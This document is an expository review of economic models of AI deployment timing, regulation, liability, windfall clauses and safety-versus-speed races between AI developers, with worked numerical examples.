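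If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, their formula implies that no sector should adopt it for 18 years, and that all sectors should have adopted it after about 43. If it grows 1.8 points faster, adoption should start after only nine years but take almost 60 to complete. A faster-growing technology is worth using sooner where it is fairly safe, but its potential damage also grows faster, which is a reason to keep it out of the most dangerous sectors for longer.

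Unregulated firms may adopt a new technology in the wrong order across sectors, as well as too early. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A uniform tax on using the technology would slow adoption in every sector without changing the order. Prohibiting it in the sectors where it could do the most harm until it has a safety record can change the order, and this advantage of prohibitions doesn't depend on Nozick's argument.

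### Whether waiting teaches anything

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the danger simply because time passes. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that some harms appear only when people use a technology widely. For example, a laboratory might find that a chatbot gives dangerous instructions, but it would not learn how the chatbot will change the way children learn.

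Gans compares the two kinds of learning in a two-period model. Suppose full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 per period but also does damage of 4 per period if it is harmful, and the discount factor is 0.9. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt AI only if the chance that it was harmful was below 25 per cent. The table gives the best level of adoption in the first period when learning is possible. Use reveals any harm with probability equal to the level of adoption, while the laboratory finds it half the time.

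| Chance that AI is harmful | 10% | 20% | 27% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from use, reversible | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Learning from use, irreversible | 100% | 69% | 45% | 0% |
| Learning in the laboratory, reversible | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Learning in the laboratory, irreversible | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the harm from a technology can be discovered only by using it, and society can withdraw it, a planner should adopt it as an experiment even when the expected damage in the first period is greater than the benefit. The payoffs in the model imply that this holds up to a 39 per cent chance of harm. Gans's published formula gives a limit of 61 per cent because it has a minus sign where there should be a plus. If society cannot withdraw the technology, partial adoption is a compromise between learning and caution.

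The case for learning by use is strong for gradual harms that a government can try to correct, such as cheating in schools, but weak for a catastrophe, because nobody could use the lesson afterwards.

### Test first, then approve

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) finds that taxes and liability can also fail when a developer is more optimistic than the regulator. Suppose that a release would earn a developer $5 billion, and that the regulator sees a 10 per cent chance of $100 billion in damage. By the regulator's estimate, full liability should deter the developer, who would owe $10 billion on average. But a developer who puts the chance at 2 per cent expects to owe only $2 billion and goes ahead. The regulator could charge optimistic developers more, but then every developer would claim to be pessimistic.

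Guerreiro and colleagues propose a procedure that doesn't require the regulator to know what developers believe. If the risk is uncertain enough, the regulator first allows a trial with enough users to be informative but few enough to limit the damage. It then uses the results to decide whether to approve a full release or order a withdrawal. The procedure still works when a firm cannot pay for all the harm it might do, and when users underestimate the harm to themselves.

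However, the procedure relies on the regulator's beliefs, and the paper also uses those beliefs to measure welfare. If the developer was right instead, the regulator may block a product that would have done more good than harm. A trial helps only if the regulator can end it. When even a small release is irreversible, the regulator must use the evidence already available to decide whether to permit it.

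In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans finds that liability for harm after it occurs often works better than restrictions in advance. The disagreement is partly about which problem matters most, since liability suits harms that a court can measure and a firm can pay for, while advance approval suits harms that are too large to compensate or that developers do not take seriously.

A trial can also give some users time to protect others. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a laboratory whose new system would help both people who repair software and people who attack it. Defenders need more time than attackers because they must build and test a repair, so giving them the system first can protect everyone. The laboratory chooses to do this in 80 to 95 per cent of the paper's simulations, although the inputs are based partly on estimates from language models.

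*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* adds that liability should sometimes be only partial in such cases. Higher liability increases spending on defence, but attackers who expect a repair will hurry to strike before it is ready.

### Voluntary and legal limits in practice

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as a real example of a limited trial. Through this project, Anthropic gave a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the model's risks before a wider release.

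Two months earlier, Anthropic had weakened a broader promise. According to Qi, it dropped its commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety measures fell behind. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that holding back "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rival laboratories continued to advance.

Qi treats this as confirmation of the model, but the corrected model supports only part of Kaplan's argument. A binding promise to release later would have helped if there were a single rival, by giving it time to improve its own system, but would have changed nothing with several rivals, as in the actual market. The model gives less reason to think that delaying a release hurts a firm, unless that firm is ahead. But Anthropic had also promised to pause scaling (training larger models), and in the model a pause in development does hurt the firm. Delaying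 a release would hurt it too if sales in the model helped pay for research, as they do in reality.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that the leaders of other American AI companies, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. In Qi's model, the minimum standard increases companies' profits, which is why they might favour a limit on everyone after abandoning a limit on themselves. Their support is therefore weak evidence of ethical motives.

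American law has so far done little to set such a standard. California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of frontier models, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Its replacement, SB 53, became law a year later. Qi describes it as requiring disclosure but no testing of quality. Disclosure could make a firm's voluntary promise more credible by helping rivals see whether the firm is keeping it, but it does not stop the firm from releasing early. Guerreiro and colleagues note that the United States otherwise relies mainly on existing liability law and on enforcement after harm occurs.

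Other governments intervene before release. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses and requires high-risk systems to pass an assessment before they reach the market. China has required generative AI services to pass a security assessment since August 2023. In Qi's terms, a test like this is a minimum standard if it has a clear pass mark, and otherwise may only be a delay. The EU has repeatedly missed its own deadlines for specifying the technical standards.

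### Whose values, and whose consent

The planner in these models adds up everyone's gains and losses, so the answer depends heavily on who is counted. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only people who are already alive. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

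The highest acceptable risk depends heavily on whether future generations count. Suppose that people alive today can expect 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 200 with it, unless it kills them all. If only their years count, the gamble is worthwhile at any risk of death below 80 per cent. Now suppose that future generations count too, that their lives together are worth 100 times those 40 years, and that a catastrophe would prevent them all. The highest acceptable risk falls to about 4 per cent. More research on AI could narrow the estimates of the risk, but it would not settle which limit a planner should use.

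Adding up gains and losses also leaves out consent. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the government can redistribute money without cost, so a release that raises total welfare could in principle leave everybody better off. But nobody can compensate the dead, and a person might refuse to accept a risk at any price. For Nozick, whether people have agreed to a risk affects whether others may impose it on them. Users in a trial can agree to take part, but the people they might harm have usually not been asked.

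Someone must also choose the standard. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, a rule against adopting the technology until the chance of disaster falls below 10 per cent would keep it out of use for 16 years, and a 1 per cent limit would keep it out for 64. If governments choose different limits, a firm can release first in the country with the loosest one, and people elsewhere may bear a risk their own government refused to allow.

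## Trading safety for speed

In Qi's model, a firm can make its product safer only by releasing it later. In safety-speed contests, firms also choose how careful to be while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that give up safety to be the first to build a very powerful AI.

### Winning by being less careful

Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the AI. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to each other team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

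Suppose that there are n teams and nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than losing to an equally careful rival. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen 1/n of the time. The two effects balance when

s = μ/(en)

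or at s = 1 if that figure is above 1. More teams make each one less careful, because a team pays for its own carelessness only if it wins, and it wins less often in a larger field. If e and μ are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five.

Knowing more about capabilities can also raise the danger. With two teams, an e of 1 and a μ of 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if both know both. A team that knows its rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals.

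Sharing discoveries is different from watching a rival's progress. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that if every laboratory published its findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace that is best for them as a group, since none could get ahead. In practice, laboratories publish after a delay and keep some research private.

### Splitting an industry into more firms

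Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give each firm a budget to divide between speed and safety. They find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

A small model of the same trade-off, with simpler equations made up for illustration, shows why. Let K be the industry's total resources, divided equally among n firms. Each firm spends a share φ of its resources on speed and the rest on safety. Its hazard rate of reaching AGI is φK/n, and its AGI would be catastrophic with probability φ. The race ends when one firm succeeds. If the AGI is safe, the winner gets V and the others get nothing. If it is catastrophic, every firm loses L. In equilibrium,

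r[V − φ(V + L)] + (1 − 1/n)φK(1 − φ)V = φ(V + L)(r + φK)

The first term is the benefit of getting AGI sooner. The second is the benefit of winning a prize that would otherwise have gone to a rival. The right side is the loss from making the firm's own AGI more dangerous. The number of firms, n, appears only in the second term. A lone firm has no rival to take the prize from, but a firm with three equal rivals loses the prize to one of them three times out of four. The benefit of speed therefore rises with n, and φ has to rise to restore the balance.

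Suppose V and L are both $100 billion, the interest rate is 4 per cent, and the industry would have a hazard rate of 0.6 a year if it spent everything on speed.

| Firms | Chance that AGI is catastrophic | Average wait for AGI (years) | Value of each firm's position ($ billion) | Chance of catastrophe if every firm's resources double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.8% | 13.1 | 48.9 | 10.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 7.7 | 13.4 | 21.0% |
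| 3 | 25.0% | 6.7 | 0 | 25.0% |
| 4 | 26.7% | 6.3 | −6.7 | 26.9% |
| 6 | 28.3% | 5.9 | −13.2 | 28.8% |

Adding a second firm accounts for most of the increase in risk. In the model, merging six firms into four would make little difference, while merging two into one would cut the risk by two-fifths. The model leaves out what a monopolist might do with its power, which is a serious objection to using mergers as a safety policy.

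### Racing at a loss

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a critical number of firms, firms race even though they expect the arrival of AGI to leave them worse off. In their illustration, that number is 2 + V/L, where V is the prize and L is the loss, so it is three when the two are equal.

With four firms, winning is worth $47 billion on average, after allowing for the risk in the winner's own AGI. A rival's win costs a firm $27 billion on average. Since each firm has a one-in-four chance of winning, it expects to lose about $8 billion when AGI arrives. All four would be better off if nobody built it. But if one firm stopped while the others carried on, its position would be worth minus $20 billion instead of minus $6.7 billion, because it would still be exposed to its rivals' mistakes and would have no chance of winning.

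This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending heavily to build it, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the paper's three authors work. Like Qi's model, it could also explain why they ask for rules that bind every company. Their behaviour has other possible explanations, such as a belief that their own company is safer than its rivals. That motive is absent from the illustration, where all firms are equally dangerous.

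With more resources, each firm spends a larger share on safety below the critical size and a larger share on speed above it. Extra resources always bring AGI closer, so firms discount its consequences less. Below the critical size, those consequences are good on average, so being in the race becomes more valuable and a firm has less reason to hurry to end it. Above the critical size, the consequences are bad on average, and a firm can improve its position only by winning.

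A limit on computing power could thus make AGI more dangerous in an industry with few firms and less dangerous in one with many. The effect may be small once there are at least two firms, judging by the last column of the table. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project or a binding commitment to safety can sometimes help, partly because private rivals may respond by slowing down.

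### When more rivals make firms more careful

A year earlier, one of the same economists had reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) found that having two competitors can be the worst case, and that adding more then makes them less reckless.

In Polborn's model, each player chooses how powerful to make its technology. A catastrophe happens if the most powerful technology exceeds an unknown limit, even if its developer would not have won. A player that is more cautious than the others therefore makes nobody safer and only reduces its own chance of winning. In any equilibrium where players don't randomise, they all choose the same level, and the player that values winning most determines which levels are possible. Everyone choosing the maximum is always an equilibrium, though players might coordinate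 on a safer one.

If π is the value of winning to the keenest player, measured against a loss of 1 from catastrophe, the incentive to go slightly further than the rest is proportional to

(N − 1)π / [N(N + π)]

where N is the number of players. When π is 0.5, this comes to 0.100 for two players, 0.095 for three and 0.043 for ten. A small advantage is less likely to decide the winner in a crowded field. When π is 2, however, the third player raises the figure from 0.250 to 0.267. Two players are the worst case only if the prize is worth less than the catastrophe would cost.

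The models disagree because they make different assumptions about when a firm's carelessness matters. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, and in the illustration above, a careless firm does damage only if it wins, so each firm has less to lose from carelessness when there are more competitors. In Polborn's model, a careless player endangers itself whether it wins or not. The first assumption suits a danger that appears only when someone completes AGI, while Polborn's suits accidents during development, such as a laboratory losing control of an unfinished system.

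The industry may also become no safer when each firm is more careful. In one version of Gan's model, every firm adds its own hazard. As more firms join, each may do less research, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

### Does safety slow a firm down?

Most of these results depend on the assumption that a firm must give up speed to become safer. That is questionable for much of what developers call safety work. Customers want a model that follows instructions and does not invent facts, so making it more reliable also makes it easier to sell. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety spending is hard to separate from improvements in quality, and that fierce competition should therefore encourage a good deal of such spending. The amount depends partly on the buyer. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, notes that demand for safety and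 security differs among the markets that AI companies serve.

Suppose that, in the illustration, each dollar spent on safety also brings AGI closer, but only by a quarter as much as a dollar spent on speed. With four firms, the chance of catastrophe then falls from 26.7 to 4.4 per cent, and AGI arrives slightly sooner. Adding firms still raises the risk, but the number of firms matters far less than how much safety spending speeds up AGI.

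The overlap is probably smallest for work on catastrophic risks, which matters most here. Customers can notice when a chatbot gives wrong answers, but not when its developer skips research on how a much more capable successor might escape control. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that frontier companies neglect such forward-looking research, and cites reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities. It is therefore reasonable to assume a trade-off between safety and speed for catastrophic risks, but not for product safety in general.

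Slowing down does not always reduce danger. In Gan's model, delay helps because safety research accumulates before more capable systems arrive. If safety research achieves nothing and the hazard comes from systems already in use, delay only prolongs exposure. When safety research does work, slowing down can reduce risk more than devoting more resources to safety. Gan starts from a scenario in which racing laboratories face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they all raise the share of computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance falls to 54 per cent. A common limit on the pace of capability research lowers it to 4 per cent. The 75 per cent is an assumption taken from a forecasting group, so the comparison between the two policies is more informative than either result.

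### Release as an experiment

In the model by Choi and colleagues, two firms can learn whether their products are safe but cannot make them safer. Each firm may release its product in the first period, or test it privately and decide in the second whether to release it. The test never flags a safe product as unsafe, but it detects an unsafe one only some of the time. Release shows everyone whether the product is safe, because an unsafe product does its damage at once. The firm then pays for its share of that damage and withdraws the product. If the product is safe, the firm keeps more than half the market when its rival enters later.

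Suppose the two products rely on the same methods, so either both are safe or both are unsafe, with a 60 per cent chance that they are unsafe. If the products are safe, the whole market is worth $10 billion in profit per period. If they are unsafe, release costs $10 billion in damages, which the firms split if they release together. The firms do not discount the future.

If both firms release early, each expects $1 billion. If both wait, each expects $1.43 billion when the test catches 90 per cent of unsafe products, but $0.47 billion when it catches 70 per cent. The pair therefore does better by waiting only with the more accurate test. Each firm's actual choice also depends on how much of the market the first to release would keep.

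| Leader's share after the rival joins | Test catches 70% | Test catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Neither releases early, though both should | Neither releases early, which is best for the pair |
| 70% | One releases and the other waits to see, which costs the pair nothing | Neither releases early, which is best for the pair |
| 80% | Both release early, which is best for the pair | Both release early or neither does |
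| 90% | Both release early, which is best for the pair | Both release early, though neither should |

The bottom right cell is a race to the bottom. A firm that released alone would expect $1.6 billion, more than the $1.43 billion it would expect if both waited. If it waited while its rival released, it would expect only $0.4 billion. Each firm therefore releases regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both end up with $1 billion. With a leader's share of 80 per cent, a firm would do whatever it expected its rival to do. When both firms release because each expects the other to, Choi and colleagues call the outcome a race driven by "fear of missing out".

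The top left cell shows the opposite failure, in which neither firm releases because each is waiting to learn from the other's release whether the product is safe. If its rival released, a firm would expect $1.6 billion from waiting and joining only if the product was safe, compared with $1 billion from releasing at the same time. If its rival waited, the firm would expect only $0.4 billion from releasing alone, less than the $0.47 billion from waiting too.

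Correlation between the products' risks makes both failures harder to avoid. If the risks were independent, neither firm could learn from the other's release, and in both cells where the firms go wrong, both firms releasing early and both waiting would each be an equilibrium. The firms could then reach the better outcome if each trusted the other to choose it. Correlation also strengthens the incentive to be first. When one product is safe, the other is more likely to be safe too, so a leader with a safe product is more likely to face a competitor, which is when its larger market share is useful.

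Sharing test results could also help. If two separate 70 per cent tests make independent errors, there is a 51 per cent chance that at least one misses the danger, but only a 9 per cent chance that both do. Firms that pooled their results and waited would each expect $1.73 billion, more than they could get by releasing early together, so the experiment on the public would no longer be worth running. The gain would be smaller if both firms used the same tests and missed the same flaws.

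### Whether competition is always dangerous

"Too little release" in this model means less than would maximize the firms' combined profit. If the damage to society is much larger than what the firms pay, the public may be better off when the firms hold back. With the 70 per cent test, society gains from early release only if the damage would be less than 1.36 times what a safe product is worth to firms and customers in one period. Competition can delay a release in this model, but that delay would be welcome if the possible harm were catastrophic.

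In Choi and colleagues' model, waiting is attractive to firms because a rival's disaster does not harm them and may leave them the whole market. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a rival's disaster hurts everyone, so waiting does not protect a firm. Competition can encourage patience when firms can survive one another's accidents and learn from them.

Choi and colleagues' results also depend on the firm being able to withdraw an unsafe product. They point out that if it cannot, it gains nothing from learning that the product is dangerous. Suppose an unsafe early release causes the same damage again in the second period. If the firms pay for all of it, releasing together costs each an expected $2 billion, and both wait in every cell of the table, so irreversibility removes both failures. If the firms pay only for the first period's damage, their incentives do not change, so they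 still race in the bottom right cell, and the public bears the rest of the harm.

Whether a developer can withdraw a model depends on how it was released. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, although it cannot undo what users have already done with it. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with a copy can keep using it. Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open-weight models as a way to reduce the advantage of being first. That might weaken the incentive to race, but it would do so by encouraging releases that developers cannot withdraw.

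## When one firm's failure would ruin every firm

Waiting does not protect a developer from a rival's disaster if that disaster would ruin everyone. Tan modelled that case in December 2025, revised the model in May 2026, and concluded that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when rivals deploy AGI.

### How the disaster cancels out

Two developers can each deploy AGI at a cost of I. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each side D. The two positions are worth

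leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

By the logic of rent equalisation, the first deployment comes when leading and following are worth the same. The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, is in both expressions and drops out when they are equated:

preemption trigger = I / [(1 − 2S)π]

Two other thresholds do depend on D. A leader expects to break even when V reaches [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]. A planner who counts both developers' losses would wait until V reaches [I + 2(1 − π)D] / π.

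Suppose I = 1, π = 0.9, D = 100 and the follower gets nothing. The preemption trigger is then about 1.1, private break-even is 12.2 and the social threshold is 23.3. Tan calls the range between the trigger and private break-even the "suicide region", because a firm there deploys even though it expects to lose by it. If D were 1,000, private break-even would rise to 112 while the trigger stayed at 1.1, so a worse catastrophe widens the region. The social threshold would be higher if the planner also counted harm to people outside the two firms.

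### When each side thinks itself safer

The disaster term no longer cancels if a developer believes that its own AGI is more likely to be safe than its rival's. Leading then has an extra benefit, which Tan calls the saviour premium:

D × (own chance of safety − rival's chance of safety)

With D at 100, a difference of one percentage point is worth 1, which equals the whole cost of deployment. A developer that put its own chance at 90 per cent and its rival's at 89 would therefore rather lead than follow, even if AGI had almost no commercial value. Both developers can reason this way, although at most one can be right that its own chance is higher. Tan finds the same argument in public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

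The premium grows with D, so the people most worried about a catastrophe may hurry the most. If each side thinks itself half a point safer, doubling D from 100 to 200 lowers the trigger from 0.56 to zero. Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that makes everyone take the danger more seriously, would not slow the race and could speed it up.

### Liability and prize sharing

Tan proposes two ways to raise the trigger. One is a liability that only the leader pays. A developer would lose as much in a disaster by following as by leading, so its own loss does not discourage it from leading. The liability therefore has to cover the whole loss to the pair, 2D. In the example, a liability of 200 raises the trigger to the social threshold of 23.3, and a smaller one of 50 would still raise it to 6.7.

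No court could collect after an existential disaster, so the developer would have to deposit the money in advance. Tan accepts that no company or government could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but thinks the rule is more practical for disasters that people would survive.

The deposit could be much smaller under the procedure the paper describes. In the equations, the leader loses its deposit only if its AGI turns out to be unsafe, which happens 10 per cent of the time. But in the text, a developer forfeits its deposit whenever it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. A guaranteed loss of 20 deters as much as a 10 per cent chance of losing 200, so a deposit of 20 would be enough. The scheme would then work like a licence, and its effect would depend on how safe an AGI had to be to get the certificate.

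The other remedy is to give the follower part of the prize. The share that raises the trigger to the social threshold is

S = (1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D]

which is about 0.48 here. Smaller shares do much less. A share of 0.40 raises the trigger only to 5.6, and 0.45 raises it to 11.1, because even a small advantage in a large prize is worth more than the cost of deploying. At 0.50 nobody gains by being first.

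Prize sharing also makes the firms better off than liability does. When V is 23.3, the leader and follower each expect a payoff of zero if they share the prize. With the liability, each expects to lose 10, so the leader still deploys at a private loss.

A windfall clause is a proposal of this kind, in which AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, by Bova, Müller and Harack, adds one to Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race in which teams give up safety to win. Donating part of the prize narrows the gap between winning and losing, so teams take fewer risks.

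Whether companies would sign the clause depends on how much they value the causes that receive the money. If two teams know each other's capabilities, and enmity and the range of capabilities are both set to 1, the chance of disaster without a clause is 67 per cent and each team expects 0.17 of the prize. If both pledge half the prize and value a donated dollar at 60 cents, the chance of disaster falls to 49 per cent and each expects 0.28. If they value a donated dollar at only 10 cents, each expects 0.11 and would not sign.

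Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor signs, so that nobody gains by letting others make the promise. They also acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts. This is a serious problem for Tan's remedy, because the model assumes that the winner dominates everyone else.

### If the rival would wait too

Tan's two payoffs cover only cases in which at least one developer deploys. When V is 5, a developer that deploys expects to lose 6.5 and one whose rival deploys first expects to lose 10, but if both wait, neither loses anything. Deploying is the better choice only for a developer that expects its rival to deploy. If each expects the other to wait, waiting is also an equilibrium of this one-time choice.

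The paper's comparison with nuclear deterrence has the same gap. Tan argues that the cost of war does restrain a nuclear power, because a country that doesn't strike first survives. With the same numbers, the trigger for a first strike would be 12.2, the same as the private break-even for AGI. The nuclear version assumes that if a country waits, its rival waits too, whereas the AGI version assumes that the rival goes ahead. The assumption about the rival, rather than the shared damage, removes D from the decision.

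The size of the catastrophe, D, matters again as soon as a developer is unsure what its rival will do. Suppose that V is 5 and that a coin toss decides which developer leads if both try to deploy. A developer should deploy only if it thinks there is at least a 79 per cent chance that its rival will try. If D were 1,000, it would need to be 98 per cent sure. A worse catastrophe therefore discourages racing, unless each side is almost certain that the other will race.

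Waiting is harder to sustain if deployment may become profitable later. Tan assumes that π rises as safety research continues. With V fixed at 5, deployment would become profitable once π passed 96 per cent, and one developer would eventually deploy. Its rival would want to deploy slightly before that, the first would want to deploy earlier still, and so on. The process stops only when leading is no better than following. At that point, the chance of safety is just 20 per cent and each developer expects to lose 80.

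This argument supports Tan's conclusion better than the cancellation alone does, but it also makes the conclusion depend on D. If the disaster would be so costly that deployment could never be profitable, the chain of reasoning has no first step and both developers can keep waiting.

The model is also only partly a real options model, because V follows geometric Brownian motion but none of the thresholds depends on its volatility. Tan acknowledges this and leaves valuing the option to wait to later research. By the usual formula, a lone developer facing these costs would wait until V reached 24 if volatility was 20 per cent, or 60 if it was 50 per cent. The preemption trigger is 1.1 in both cases. Weeds found that high volatility can lead two rivals to hold back together. We cannot tell from Tan's model whether shared catastrophe would rule out that outcome, because the model does not compare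 deploying with the value of waiting.

### A dilemma or a problem of trust

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research institute RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) include the case in which both sides hold back. They model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with fewer precautions. The first to build AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe. A country at the baseline pace has a chance x, below one half, of beating a rival that accelerates.

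Accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at the baseline pace. If it is less than c, they are in a coordination game, where each wants to do what the other does.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, so the gain from accelerating alone is 16 before the cost.

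| Cost of catastrophe risk (c) | Both at baseline | Accelerate alone | Stay at baseline while rival accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 66 | 34 | 50 |
| 30 | 60 | 46 | 14 | 30 |

In both rows, when the rival accelerates, a country's payoff is 16 higher if it accelerates too than if it stays at the baseline. The cost cancels, as in Tan's model, because the country incurs it either way. When the rival stays at the baseline, the cost affects the choice, and a cost of 30 is enough to make restraint an equilibrium.

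Tan replies that the RAND model describes a choice made before the race begins, whereas AGI developers are already racing. But a race that has begun can still stop if developers can observe one another and respond. Abraham and colleagues show why in a repeated version of their game. Suppose that in the first row, a prisoner's dilemma, both countries agree to stay at the baseline, and that once one accelerates, both accelerate for good. A country that breaks the agreement gets 66 if AGI arrives before its rival can respond and 50 if it doesn't, compared with 60 for keeping the agreement. If we ignore profits earned before AGI arrives, the country should keep the agreement when AGI has less than a 62.5 per cent chance of arriving before the rival responds. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

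Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing to build it would risk war and loss of control. They conclude that states that put survival first should prefer to cooperate if they can trust their rivals to do the same. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that accumulating catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

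### How far two firms go when each can see the other stop

*Racing to Ruin* studies when two firms that are already racing would stop. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms advance at the same speed and that a firm that stops cannot restart. The hazard rate of a disaster depends on the more advanced of the two technologies. The risk ends only when both firms have stopped, and they then keep earning profits from what they have built. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits.

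If each firm sees at once when the other stops, there is an upper limit on how far they go. A firm that is level with its rival compares the hazard rate with the percentage by which its profits would grow if it advanced and the rival stood still. Once the hazard rate exceeds that percentage, a firm that stops knows its rival will stop too, because the rival would not find it worthwhile to continue even if its competitor stood still. The lower limit is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never left the starting line.

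In one of the paper's examples, firms compete for shares of a growing market. Each year of progress raises the total prize by about 30 per cent. A firm that pulls ahead of an equal rival also takes customers from it, which at first raises the leader's profits at a further 50 per cent a year. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 a year and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4.

| Stopping point | Years of development | Hazard rate | Chance of a disaster by then |
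|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the two firms together | 1.0 | 0.30 | 22% |
| Lower limit | 1.9 | 0.43 | 44% |
| Upper limit | 3.5 | 0.80 | 78% |

The firms would do best to stop after one year, when the hazard matches the 30 per cent growth in the market. Neither will, because each also counts the customers it could take from the other. With these numbers, the paper describes an equilibrium in which both continue to the upper limit. Being able to see each other stop prevents an endless race, but it still lets the firms go much too far.

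The size of the danger matters in this model, unlike in Tan's. If the hazard started at 0.4 instead of 0.2, the upper limit would fall from 3.5 years to 1.7. In this model, a firm can end the danger by stopping, because its rival responds.

### Slow detection and distrust

A firm has less reason to stop if its rival may take a long time to notice. Until then, the firm's own technology stands still, the rival takes its customers and the danger continues. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, the interest rate is 10 per cent and continued development leads to disaster after one year on average. A firm's own progress raises its profits at 50 per cent a year, and its rival's progress lowers them at 25 per cent a year. Each firm is worth 10 years of current profits if both stop now, and 1.18 years if both race until the disaster. A firm that stops alone and is never noticed is worth only 0.74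 years of current profits.

In this example, racing until disaster is an equilibrium if the average time to detection is more than 15 years. With faster detection, the firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. They may still go past the upper limit, because each would like to stop second, but the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the detection delay.

Fifteen years is so long that, with these numbers, slow detection alone would rarely be the obstacle, and distrust is a bigger one. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. The firms could agree to stop on a certain date, but each would be tempted to continue until it had proof that the other had stopped. Or one firm could stop first and hope that the other would follow.

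The table gives the value of each plan, in years of current profits, for a firm that sees an 8.3 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop.

| Average time to detect a stop | Stop on the agreed date | Wait for proof that the rival has stopped | Stop first | Never stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 years | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

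Faster detection can end one form of cooperation before it makes another possible. When detection takes 3.3 years, waiting for proof that a rival has stopped is too dangerous, so both firms can keep the agreement. When it takes one year, each firm does better by waiting for proof than by keeping the agreement, so neither stops. Stopping first is not worthwhile either, and every equilibrium is a race to disaster. When detection takes six months, the rival would follow soon enough to make stopping first slightly better than racing.

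With these numbers, faster detection takes away the chance to cooperate only over a narrow range of beliefs, when the firm sees roughly a 7 to 12 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. A more trusting firm can still cooperate under faster detection, while for a less trusting firm the agreement fails even when detection is slow. The result is a reason to build trust as well as monitoring systems, but a weak argument against monitoring.

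Fast detection doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. In the last row, there is an equilibrium in which one willing firm stops and the other follows. But the paper's upper bound on the chance that two willing firms race forever is 90 per cent, and it would still be 30 per cent with instant detection.

### Keeping pace with safety research

Stopping for good is drastic, and few people propose it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose any speed from zero to one and change it whenever they like. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, between those limits. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities are at or below the level safety research has reached. If either firm exceeds that level, both face a hazard rate of disaster, λ, which is easiest to analyse when constant.

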